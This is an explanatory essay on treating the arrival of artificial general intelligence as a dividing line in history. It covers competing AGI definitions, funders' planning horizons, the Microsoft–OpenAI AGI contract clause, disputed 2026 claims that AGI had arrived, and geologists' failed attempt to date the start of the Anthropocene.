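# Before and After AGI: What Happens When a Single Transition Is Treated as a Dividing Line in History

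## What it means to divide history at AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. People who plan for its arrival often divide time into before and after AGI, much as others speak of time before and after the Anthropocene, the geological epoch that some scientists proposed to mark human influence on the planet. This habit, which can be described as "binary time," appears in conference titles and casual talk, and it has begun to affect what charities and their funders will pay for.

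*How I'm thinking about the next 3 years* (Dupuis, 2026) addresses people whose first aim is to reduce extreme suffering, including that of animals, and divides what they might do into "pre-transition" and "post-transition" work. Pre-transition work has a track record and gives feedback, but it "must pay off quickly", and its effects will probably not outlast the change. Post-transition work could matter enormously, but it is hard to tell whether a given effort would help or do harm. Dupuis puts the transition perhaps three to fifteen years away. The longer a pre-transition project takes to pay off, the worse it looks, because the transition is more likely to come first. A two-year campaign to get hens out of cages would still make sense, but a twelve-year programme to train farm inspectors probably would not, even if it looked good before AI was considered.

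Conrad (2026), a grantmaker for alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that funders outside the AI field are not yet taking AGI timelines seriously enough. Conrad thinks there is at least an even chance that AGI or something like it arrives within one to six years, and compares this to 2023 and 2024, when global health and climate funders faced a roughly 50% chance of a second Trump presidency. Most were unprepared when it led to the loss of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and much of the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law. The comparison is a fair criticism of complacency, but AGI, unlike an election, has no scheduled date and no procedure for declaring that it has happened.

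### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ, and AI could meet one years before another. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's mission, quoted in *agi (disambiguation)*, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The median person could not do most skilled jobs, so a system might meet DeepMind's definition and remain well short of OpenAI's. Toner (2026) concluded in *The term AGI is almost useless* that different people now imagine quite different things when they hear the term.

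Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He left open that such AI might lack many human abilities. AI that could do only chemistry and engineering, for example, might qualify without being general. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

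Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in most or all domains. Genewein and colleagues require such a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. (Limiting the experts to 2010 technology prevents them from winning by building a superintelligence first.) This standard is far above the level of the median person, and someone who speaks of the world "after AGI" may mean a world with AI at either level.

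An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. Researchers disagree about how strongly the evidence supports such a process.

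### From the singularity to "post-AGI"

The idea of a line past which forecasts fail is older than the term AGI. Accounts of it usually start with a sentence in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled talking with von Neumann, the mathematician, about how technology was accelerating. Change seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and did not say which of them chose the words. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace worry about acceleration back further, to the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and came to expect that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

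Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made superhuman intelligence central to the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reasoned that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including progress in creating still greater intelligence. Forecasters' models all come from the period when humans drove progress, which is why Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation brought them to it soon. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

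Vinge described a less clear-cut division than his readers took from him. He expected people to see the change coming, as automation took over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas spread ever faster, so the years before his line would not be ordinary. He also didn't describe a stable period after it, since superhuman minds would go on to make greater ones on shorter and shorter timescales. And although he said we could not see past the line, he spent several pages on what minds there might be like.

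The word "singularity" also carries two images, one from mathematics and one from black holes. In the mathematical image, a quantity keeps doubling, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole endless series fits inside eight years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on a definite date. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems frictions usually slow growth long before that date and bend the curve into an S, and that people now use "singularity" even for fast growth with no such point. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, thinks the term owes more to the black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies past it from anyone outside. People who talk about a singularity tend to combine a date from the first image with a hidden future from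 the second, though neither image supplies both.

Fisher and Severini describe how the word "Singularity" later fell out of favour. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had called the Singularity humanity's destiny, and some writers who shared much of his outlook dropped the vocabulary because they found the religious tone embarrassing. Fisher and Severini think it is not clear that these writers also dropped the assumptions.

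The current term "post-AGI" is used more for planning than for prediction. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud and colleagues convened a meeting on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" in July 2025. The call for the third in the series, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked what "good stable states" people might hope to reach. ICLR's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026), at one of the main machine-learning conferences, told researchers to set aside whether AGI will happen and to ask how their work could stay relevant once it has. At Davos in January 2026, the World Economic Forum held a session called "The Day After AGI" with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Introducing the recording, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety for the Forum, said that AGI is not something people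 will wake up to one morning. He called it jagged, meaning superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. If he is right, the session's title may be wrong to imply that AGI will arrive on a particular day.

### Four assumptions

Someone who asks whether a project "pays off before AGI" is usually relying on four separate claims.

1. There is one boundary. The changes that matter to work, war, science and law come close enough together for a single line to stand for all of them.
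2. People can locate it. They can date it in advance, at least roughly, or they will recognise it when it comes.
3. The world before it is roughly today's world, so plans for those years can take present conditions as given.
4. The world after it is one settled state, which planners can aim at or write off as a whole.

Dupuis comes close to holding all four. He gives a range of years for a single "event horizon." People can extrapolate from current trends until that point, after which whoever holds power will probably hold it forever. Dupuis also qualifies this view more than most. An appendix describes futures without a permanent winner, including a treaty that slows AI down and a nuclear war, and Dupuis grants that early victories can still matter after the transition by winning allies and credibility. There is some tension between his claim that the world after the transition is too alien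 to predict and his strong prediction that its distribution of power will be permanent. Both might be roughly right, since one can expect a regime to last without knowing what it will want. But the dividing line alone doesn't establish permanence, so Dupuis needs a separate argument for it, which he bases on automated armies and better surveillance.

The four claims are largely independent, except that the second depends on the first, since nobody can locate a single boundary that doesn't exist. People accept some of the claims and reject others. Vinge, for example, firmly believed in one boundary, but he expected strange years before it and unsettled ones after. He also thought the event that triggered it would probably surprise even the researchers involved.

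Some people who expect a great deal from AI doubt the first claim. Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use in the early 2000s, co-authored the DeepMind report, which suggests that the image of a single transformative step "could be inaccurate" and that a series of transformative changes may be a better one. The reasoning is that if progress continues past the human level, further changes will follow whatever happens there. Eden cites an older example, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts both acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to rank this step above the earlier arrivals of more complex systems. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, a post written for charitable funders, argues that even if AGI is near, the transition may be "protracted and patchy", which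 would leave time for projects that a single early date would rule out.

*agi (disambiguation)* focuses more on the second claim. It describes coming to think that AI matters a great deal and that nobody will know AGI when they see it. It predicts that some company will announce it has reached AGI and people will argue over whether it counts, while the world looks much as it did the day before.

Someone could reject all four and still expect AI to change almost everything. Work by Genewein and colleagues could be used to support this view. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year, or about a million over ten years. A job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would then need a little under a thousand. They expect that cheap and plentiful machine thinking would reorganise work and politics much as mechanical industry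 did, even if the most advanced systems stopped improving. They acknowledge that the estimate may be off. But because the estimated cost falls by the same factor every year, no single year on the curve divides the others into a before and an after.

### Why careful people use it

The framing is still useful, partly because it is simple. A grantmaker with forty applications cannot build a model of the future for each, but can judge in an afternoon whether a project would produce results before AGI. The framing also conveys urgency. Conrad complains that funders acknowledge forecasts of AGI and then carry on as before, which is harder to do when there is a deadline. *Input needed*, an appeal for ideas on how the animal movement should adapt to AI, seeks strategies that could survive an "event horizon" or else "pay off quickly enough to matter beforehand". That demanding standard would rule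 out some plans that deserve to be rejected.

The best reason for dividing history at AGI is probably that it stops people from projecting today's institutions forward without noticing, though it is a crude way to do this. Most long-range plans assume that there will still be a ministry to lobby and a labour market to train people for. Dupuis asks whether anyone in the 1820s could have predicted factory farming, and what happens to planning if a century of change takes place in ten years. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for proposals from a large philanthropic funder, admits that global health philanthropy has "historically assumed relative continuity with the past".

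People can stop assuming that the future will resemble the present without dividing history at AGI. Mousa describes several worlds that AI might produce and asks what would be worth funding in each. In one, explosive growth makes it technically possible to end global poverty quickly, but the gains may not reach the poor. In another, automation brings factories back to rich countries and takes over the remote services that poorer countries sell abroad, so a large young population turns from an advantage into a burden. Applicants for funding have to give up the assumption of continuity, but they don't first have to agree on when AGI arrives.

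## Where the line falls, and what happened when people relied on it

Some people have to agree on when AGI arrives. For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when it arrived, and the two companies rewrote those terms twice in six months. In September 2026, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and specialists disagreed about whether he was right and whether anyone could tell. Both cases test the second of the four assumptions, that people can locate the boundary.

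### Definitions that come apart

Common definitions of AGI look alike at first. The first four below come from a list by Toner, a former OpenAI board member. The fifth comes from a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others, which Todd summarises in *Do we already have AGI?*.

| Whose definition | What the AI must do | How much it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Most such work |
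| Google DeepMind | At least match people at cognitive tasks | Most tasks |
| Demis Hassabis | Show the cognitive capabilities that people have | All of them |
| François Chollet | Learn new skills efficiently, outside its training data | No list of tasks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Match people's cognitive versatility | Ten named abilities |

Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, but his definition is stricter than his company's. OpenAI has used a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, bases his definition on learning. A system that could do every existing job from memory would not meet it if the system could not learn a new one efficiently.

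The differences between these definitions matter because AI has turned out to be jagged, reaching human level on some tasks well before others. Toner thinks it once seemed reasonable to expect AI to improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, in which case it would meet all the definitions at about the same time. Suppose, for example, that there are only ten kinds of cognitive task, and AI reaches human level on them in 2023, 2024, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2029, 2032 and 2038. It then matches people on most tasks (six of the ten) in 2026, on nearly all (nine) in 2032, and on all ten in 2038. Three forecasters who agreed on all of this could still date AGI up to twelve years apart because they used different definitions. If AI had reached human level on all ten tasks within a single year, their dates would differ by a year at most.

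A definition of AGI that requires AI to do "all" tasks isn't met until AI can do the last one, while a definition that requires "most" is met once AI can do more than half of them. OpenAI's charter also weights tasks by economic value, so a task that matters little to an employer could delay AGI for years under Hassabis's definition without affecting the date under OpenAI's.

According to Todd, the best AI systems in spring 2026 knew more languages than any person and could complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours. But they were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also often failed at simple web navigation, and struggled to run a vending machine when a customer was trying to scam them. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten abilities in the Bengio paper, where 100% is human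 level. It was close to human level in knowledge, reading, writing and maths, but far below it in speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. Todd concluded that AI had not yet met the most prominent definitions of AGI.

Others think AI met their standard for AGI years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks today's systems still don't qualify. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading. Agüera y Arcas and Bach probably agree on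 most of what current systems can do. They disagree about what should count as AGI, which more testing would not settle.

### Inside the "fuzzy cloud"

Toner accepts that vague words such as "love" and "justice" can be useful. She argues that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and that the term's usefulness depends on how far away the cloud is. In the early 2000s, AI systems did narrow tasks such as recognising zip codes or detecting credit card fraud. Every version of AGI was a long way off, so the term pointed listeners in roughly the right direction even if they imagined different things. By 2026 the term no longer gave a direction, because the best systems were inside the cloud, past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others'.

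She imagines three people who think they mean the same thing by "AGI". One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. A plan for "after AGI" would already be out of date under the first definition and might be centuries early under the other two.

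Toner disputes the common assumption that people will know AGI when they see it. Looking at much the same systems, serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. She dates the term's failure to 2022, when ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a sense that earlier AI was not. She wants people to name the particular change they expect, such as the full automation of AI research. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that AGI is a milestone at all.

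Toner makes a convincing case about communication, but important changes could still happen inside the cloud, and she doesn't claim otherwise. Todd agrees that more precise terms would be better, but he gives a reason to care about the human level. AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool, while AI that could do almost everything a person can might act more like an addition to the workforce, with very different effects on growth. Toner's remedy may also be temporary. She still recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's because that cloud is still distant, but by her reasoning, the word should stop being useful as systems get close to it.

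### A scale in place of a threshold

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had proposed a replacement for the yes-or-no question three years earlier. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) used the name "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t* per task. The time limit applies to the experts, and Ngo set aside how much computing the AI uses.

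A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-minute AGI would also need to answer questions about a short passage and carry out simple computer tasks. A one-hour AGI would need to handle exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-day AGI to develop a new app or negotiate a business deal, and a one-month AGI to found a startup. A one-year AGI would have to beat experts at basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. Ngo extended the scale to groups by defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as one that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically used "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

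Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. Asked when AI would stay coherent over several days, he gave a "very haphazard" guess that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half. Starting from one second, that gives about 100 seconds by spring 2026. No single value of *t* fits Todd's description of that spring. Systems could do coding tasks of several hours, or more than 10,000 seconds, which is at least a hundred times the guess, but they often failed at web navigation that takes a person about a minute.

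One commenter on Ngo's post had expected trouble of this kind. The commenter compared two tasks that might each take a person a month: summarising an enormous book and designing a new kind of lidar, a laser sensor. AI could probably do the first soon, the commenter thought, but language models might never do the second, because it requires building a set of new concepts. Ngo replied that AI would not master all tasks of the same length at once, but would master them closer together than one would expect without his framework. The evidence for that prediction is mixed so far.

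The scale still improves on a single threshold because someone can report one value for programming and another for browsing, which is more informative than "not yet". But Ngo's definition also uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks", so every point on the scale has the same vague boundary as the original line.

### The Microsoft contract

Researchers can leave the definition of AGI open, but the parties to a contract may need an answer by a particular date. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public wording of the best-known example. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

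The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't say how to measure "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year contained a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, though someone would still have to judge what a system was "able" to earn. It is also a strange measure of intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion by selling a fairly modest product to enough people.

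In October 2025 the companies agreed new terms as part of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. Microsoft's licence to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered those built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer put all its rights at risk. Other terms still depended on the panel. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and The Decoder reported that revenue sharing would continue until verification.

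On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". They amended the agreement again on 27 April.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

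OpenAI said that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which observers took to mean that the clause was gone. Willison wrote that it was dead "as far as I can tell", and a news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later supported this reading, telling reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

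It is less clear why the companies gave up the clause. OpenAI said that the amendment "simplifies the partnership". According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon had said that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the related cloud deal. The amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. That could explain the change even if neither company was worried about defining AGI.

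The terms show why a vague trigger was a problem. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. While those payments were due to stop at AGI, OpenAI stood to gain from an earlier date and Microsoft from a later one, and a one-year disagreement could have been worth billions of dollars. The companies tried a profit figure, which replaced AGI with something easier to measure. They also tried a panel, which would have allowed a decision without making AGI any less vague, just as a jury can decide whether a driver took reasonable care. They then settled on calendar dates, which require no judgement about AI.

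### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four months after the clause disappeared. Brockman ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presented his remarks as an unqualified claim that AGI had arrived. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI.

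Fuller accounts of the briefing are less definite. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted. He thought it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another reporter's account, in which someone asked directly whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

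He had gone into more detail before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He did say that "we're into the AGI era now", but suggested that the model to cross most people's threshold might have been the previous one, Astra, or the next. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, links to this interview as the source of a firmer remark, "For me personally, I do think we're there". That sentence isn't in the published transcript, though it matches the personal view that Fried reported. On this record, OpenAI's president has given a personal opinion, but the company has made no formal declaration.

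Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A few days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

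Both companies had something to gain. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 to come. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* links the phrase "AGI era" to OpenAI's planned stock market listing, but accepts that Brockman might well be right. Nobody has shown that either man spoke for these reasons. Still, a seller's announcement that a product has passed a threshold with no agreed test is weak evidence that it has.

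### Astra against the tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or test. No test is generally accepted, but the paper compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, to a set of ten tasks from the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

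Astra's scores, most of them reported by OpenAI, were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, it scored 57.2% with tools.

The result that drew the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out their rules without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured Astra at 62.7% with the standard set-up it uses for every company's models, and at 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. A sceptic could point to the lower score, and a believer could reply that nobody would use the model without its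 memory. Todd had addressed a similar question in the spring, when some people argued that the raw intelligence for AGI existed and only needed the right software around it. He answered that if nobody had built that software, AGI did not yet exist. By this reasoning the higher score is fair, because the adapter exists.

Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model, according to OpenAI figures reported by Forlini. To someone who defines AGI as Chollet does, that jump might look like a sharp line. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and had earlier cautioned that a near-perfect score should not count as proof.

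The launch offered little direct evidence on whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which the company has used since 2018. OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out. The omission doesn't count against Astra's other results.

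The AGI Society also raised the question of what counts as one system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. This is evidence about what OpenAI's models can do together, but a definition of AGI usually describes a single system, and the result does not show that either model has all the abilities involved.

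Experts disagreed with Brockman for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought the claim was probably false. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, which is a prediction someone could check. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought there was no stable definition to judge the claim by. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so under OpenAI's charter the threshold could move even if AI did not change. Johnson's objection is more troubling for anyone who plans around AGI, because building a better model would not resolve it. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, told Musser that Astra only did things he could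 do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

The episode went much as *agi (disambiguation)* had predicted, down to the argument over whether the announcement counted.

### Blurred lines that still matter

None of this shows that AGI is an empty idea. No particular number of hairs makes a man bald or not bald, yet some men are plainly bald. Children become adults gradually, over years, but the difference between the two is still enormous. Someone who says that human-level AI will change the world may be right even if nobody can name the week it arrives.

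The law uses a birthday to mark the start of adulthood. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody matures overnight at eighteen, but age is easy to verify and tracks maturity closely enough for most purposes. A date for AGI would be harder to choose because the candidate tests give different results. The same model scored 97.6% on one and 41.4% on another. Choosing a test therefore means taking a side in the dispute over what AGI is, and that choice could move the date by years.

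How much this matters depends on how the line is used. If both ends of Dupuis's range of three to fifteen years were uncertain by a year, the verdict on a two-year campaign for hens would not change, but the verdict on a four-year project easily could. When a licence lapses or a payment stops on the day AGI arrives, even a few months of uncertainty may be too much, so the parties need to agree in advance on a test and a judge, or simply on a date.

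Nothing of this kind depended on Brockman's words on 3 September 2026. If he had said "Welcome to the AGI era" a year after the October 2025 agreement, with its terms still in force, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to settle whether this was a declaration before any panel could consider whether it was true.

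## The failed attempt to date the start of the Anthropocene

OpenAI and Microsoft planned a panel to rule on when AGI had arrived, and apparently dropped the idea within months. Geologists already have standing committees that rule on boundaries in geological time using written criteria. Between 2009 and 2024 they tried and failed to settle when the Anthropocene began, although hardly anyone involved doubted that people had transformed the planet. This is probably the best-documented attempt to draw a before-and-after line through a change that is still under way.

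### One layer at one site

In geology, an epoch is a formal unit of time with one start date worldwide. The current epoch, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago, as the last ice age ended. Lewis and Maslin (2015), in *Defining the Anthropocene*, explain how geologists fix such a date. They look for a global change that left a marker in layered material such as rock, lake mud or glacier ice, then choose one site where the marker is clear. The marker's level at that site, called a "golden spike", becomes the boundary for the whole planet. The layers must be continuous above and below the marker, and researchers must be able to match its level to deposits elsewhere. An epoch ends only when the next one begins, so setting a start date for the Anthropocene would also have set the end of the Holocene.

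The marker can be minor compared with the change it stands for. The marker for the end of the Cretaceous, when the dinosaurs died out, is a peak in iridium, a metal left by an impact from space. The marker for the start of the Silurian, 443.8 million years ago, is the first appearance of one species of plankton.

Geologists placed the start of the Holocene at a depth of 1,492.25 metres in a Greenland ice core, where the chemistry of the ice shifts abruptly. But climate, atmosphere and wildlife took decades to millennia to reach their new state, and *What should the Anthropocene mean?* (Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ice sheets had begun melting about 8,000 years earlier. So geologists can give a gradual change a sharp boundary, as long as they can find the same level around the world.

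### The candidate dates

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen improvised the word "Anthropocene" at a meeting in 2000. According to *Strata and Three Stories* (Thomas and Zalasiewicz, 2020), he was irritated that his colleagues kept referring to the Holocene, an epoch of relative stability, while discussing a planet that was no longer stable. He suggested that the new epoch had started in the late eighteenth century. Other researchers proposed dates thousands of years apart.

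| Proposed start | Main evidence | What falls before the line |
|---|---|---|
| Several thousand years ago | Methane rising as rice farming and herding spread | Early hunting, the use of fire and the loss of many large mammals |
| 1610 | A dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide | The origins of farming and the first century of European colonisation in the Americas |
| Late eighteenth century | The improved steam engine and increased coal burning | The growth of colonial empires and global trade |
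| Mid-twentieth century | Radioactive fallout from bomb tests | The industrial revolution and both world wars |

The case for dating the Anthropocene to early farming rests largely on methane, a greenhouse gas. Methane levels fell during the first half of the Holocene, then began to rise about 5,000 years ago. *The Anthropocene Divide* (Bauer and Ellis, 2018) cites research that matches this rise, recorded in Greenland ice, to archaeological estimates of rice growing and livestock in South and East Asia. Gizmodo's *When Did the Anthropocene Begin?* reports that critics thought there were too few people at the time to have such an effect. Lewis and Maslin considered the date a weak candidate because it lacked corroborating geological evidence.

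Lewis and Maslin concluded that only 1610 and 1964 met the formal criteria for the start of the Anthropocene. After Europeans reached the Americas, Indigenous people died in enormous numbers, and forest grew back over their farmland. This regrowth may have removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to cause a dip of about ten parts per million, centred on 1610. *The Orbis spike* (2015), a blog post named after this dip, quotes Dana Luciano's comment that this was the first proposal Luciano knew of to recognise genocide as part of the cause of a new epoch. But Zalasiewicz and colleagues point out that the dip was small and brief compared with the rise of about 140 parts per million over the past two centuries. Maize pollen, another trace of contact between the continents, appears at different times in different places, over several centuries.

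The steam engine is a more familiar turning point, but Lewis and Maslin found no global marker in the geological layers that matches it. The strongest signals come from the mid-twentieth century, though researchers have suggested different start dates within that period: 1945 for the first atomic explosion, 1952 for the first hydrogen bomb test, and 1964 for the peak in fallout.

The choice of date involved more than technical questions. Lewis and Maslin warned that an early date might make today's environmental change seem normal, while one in the industrial era might help people assign responsibility for carbon emissions to particular countries.

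### Crawford Lake and the vote

In 2009 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, the committee responsible for the past 2.6 million years of the geological timescale, set up the Anthropocene Working Group to consider whether to add the Anthropocene to it. According to the subcommission's *Working Group on the ‘Anthropocene’*, the group voted 29 to 4 in 2019 in favor of treating the Anthropocene as a formal unit defined by a golden spike, and by the same margin for marking its start with a signal from the mid-twentieth century.

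Teams of researchers then studied twelve sites on five continents. The working group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario, Canada, where sediment settles in undisturbed seasonal layers. It placed the boundary between the summer and autumn layers of 1952, where plutonium from the first hydrogen bomb test begins to rise sharply. It proposed that the epoch nominally began at 7:15 in the morning on 1 November 1952, local time at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific, where the bomb went off. Hadly and Barnosky, in *Love it or hate it, the Anthropocene is here to stay*, stress that the plutonium was only a line geologists could trace across the globe. The group did not think bomb tests had caused the new epoch.

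The proposal needed 60% support in each of three committees, and the first, a subcommission, rejected it. Zhong (2024), in *Are We in the ‘Anthropocene,’ the Human Age?*, reported 12 votes against, 4 in favour and 2 abstentions. Sources disagree about how many members could vote. The Institut Botànic de Barcelona's *The proposal for the ‘Anthropocene’ as a new geological epoch* (2024) gives 18. The International Union of Geological Sciences' *The Anthropocene* (2024) counts three abstentions and three members who did not vote, for a total of 22. The four votes in favour therefore represent 22% or 18% of the members, depending on the source.

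Jan Zalasiewicz, who chaired the subcommission and had led the working group early on, asked for an annulment. His complaint, which Angus (2024) reprints in *Anti-Anthropocene vote is ‘null and void’*, cites a rule that members lose their vote after twelve consecutive years. By his count, this disqualified 11 of the 16 people who had voted, leaving too few for a quorum. He also objected that the organisers had cut the discussion short and had not let the working group revise its proposal. The point about eligibility could have mattered, because the totals don't show how the other five people voted, and anywhere from none to four of them could have supported the proposal.

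On 20 March the International Union of Geological Sciences, the field's governing body, ruled that the vote was valid. The executive of the International Commission on Stratigraphy, the subcommission's parent body, had already accepted it. So had 15 of the 17 subcommission chairs; one abstained and one declared a conflict of interest. The union said the organisers had followed the statutes, but it did not discuss the term limits.

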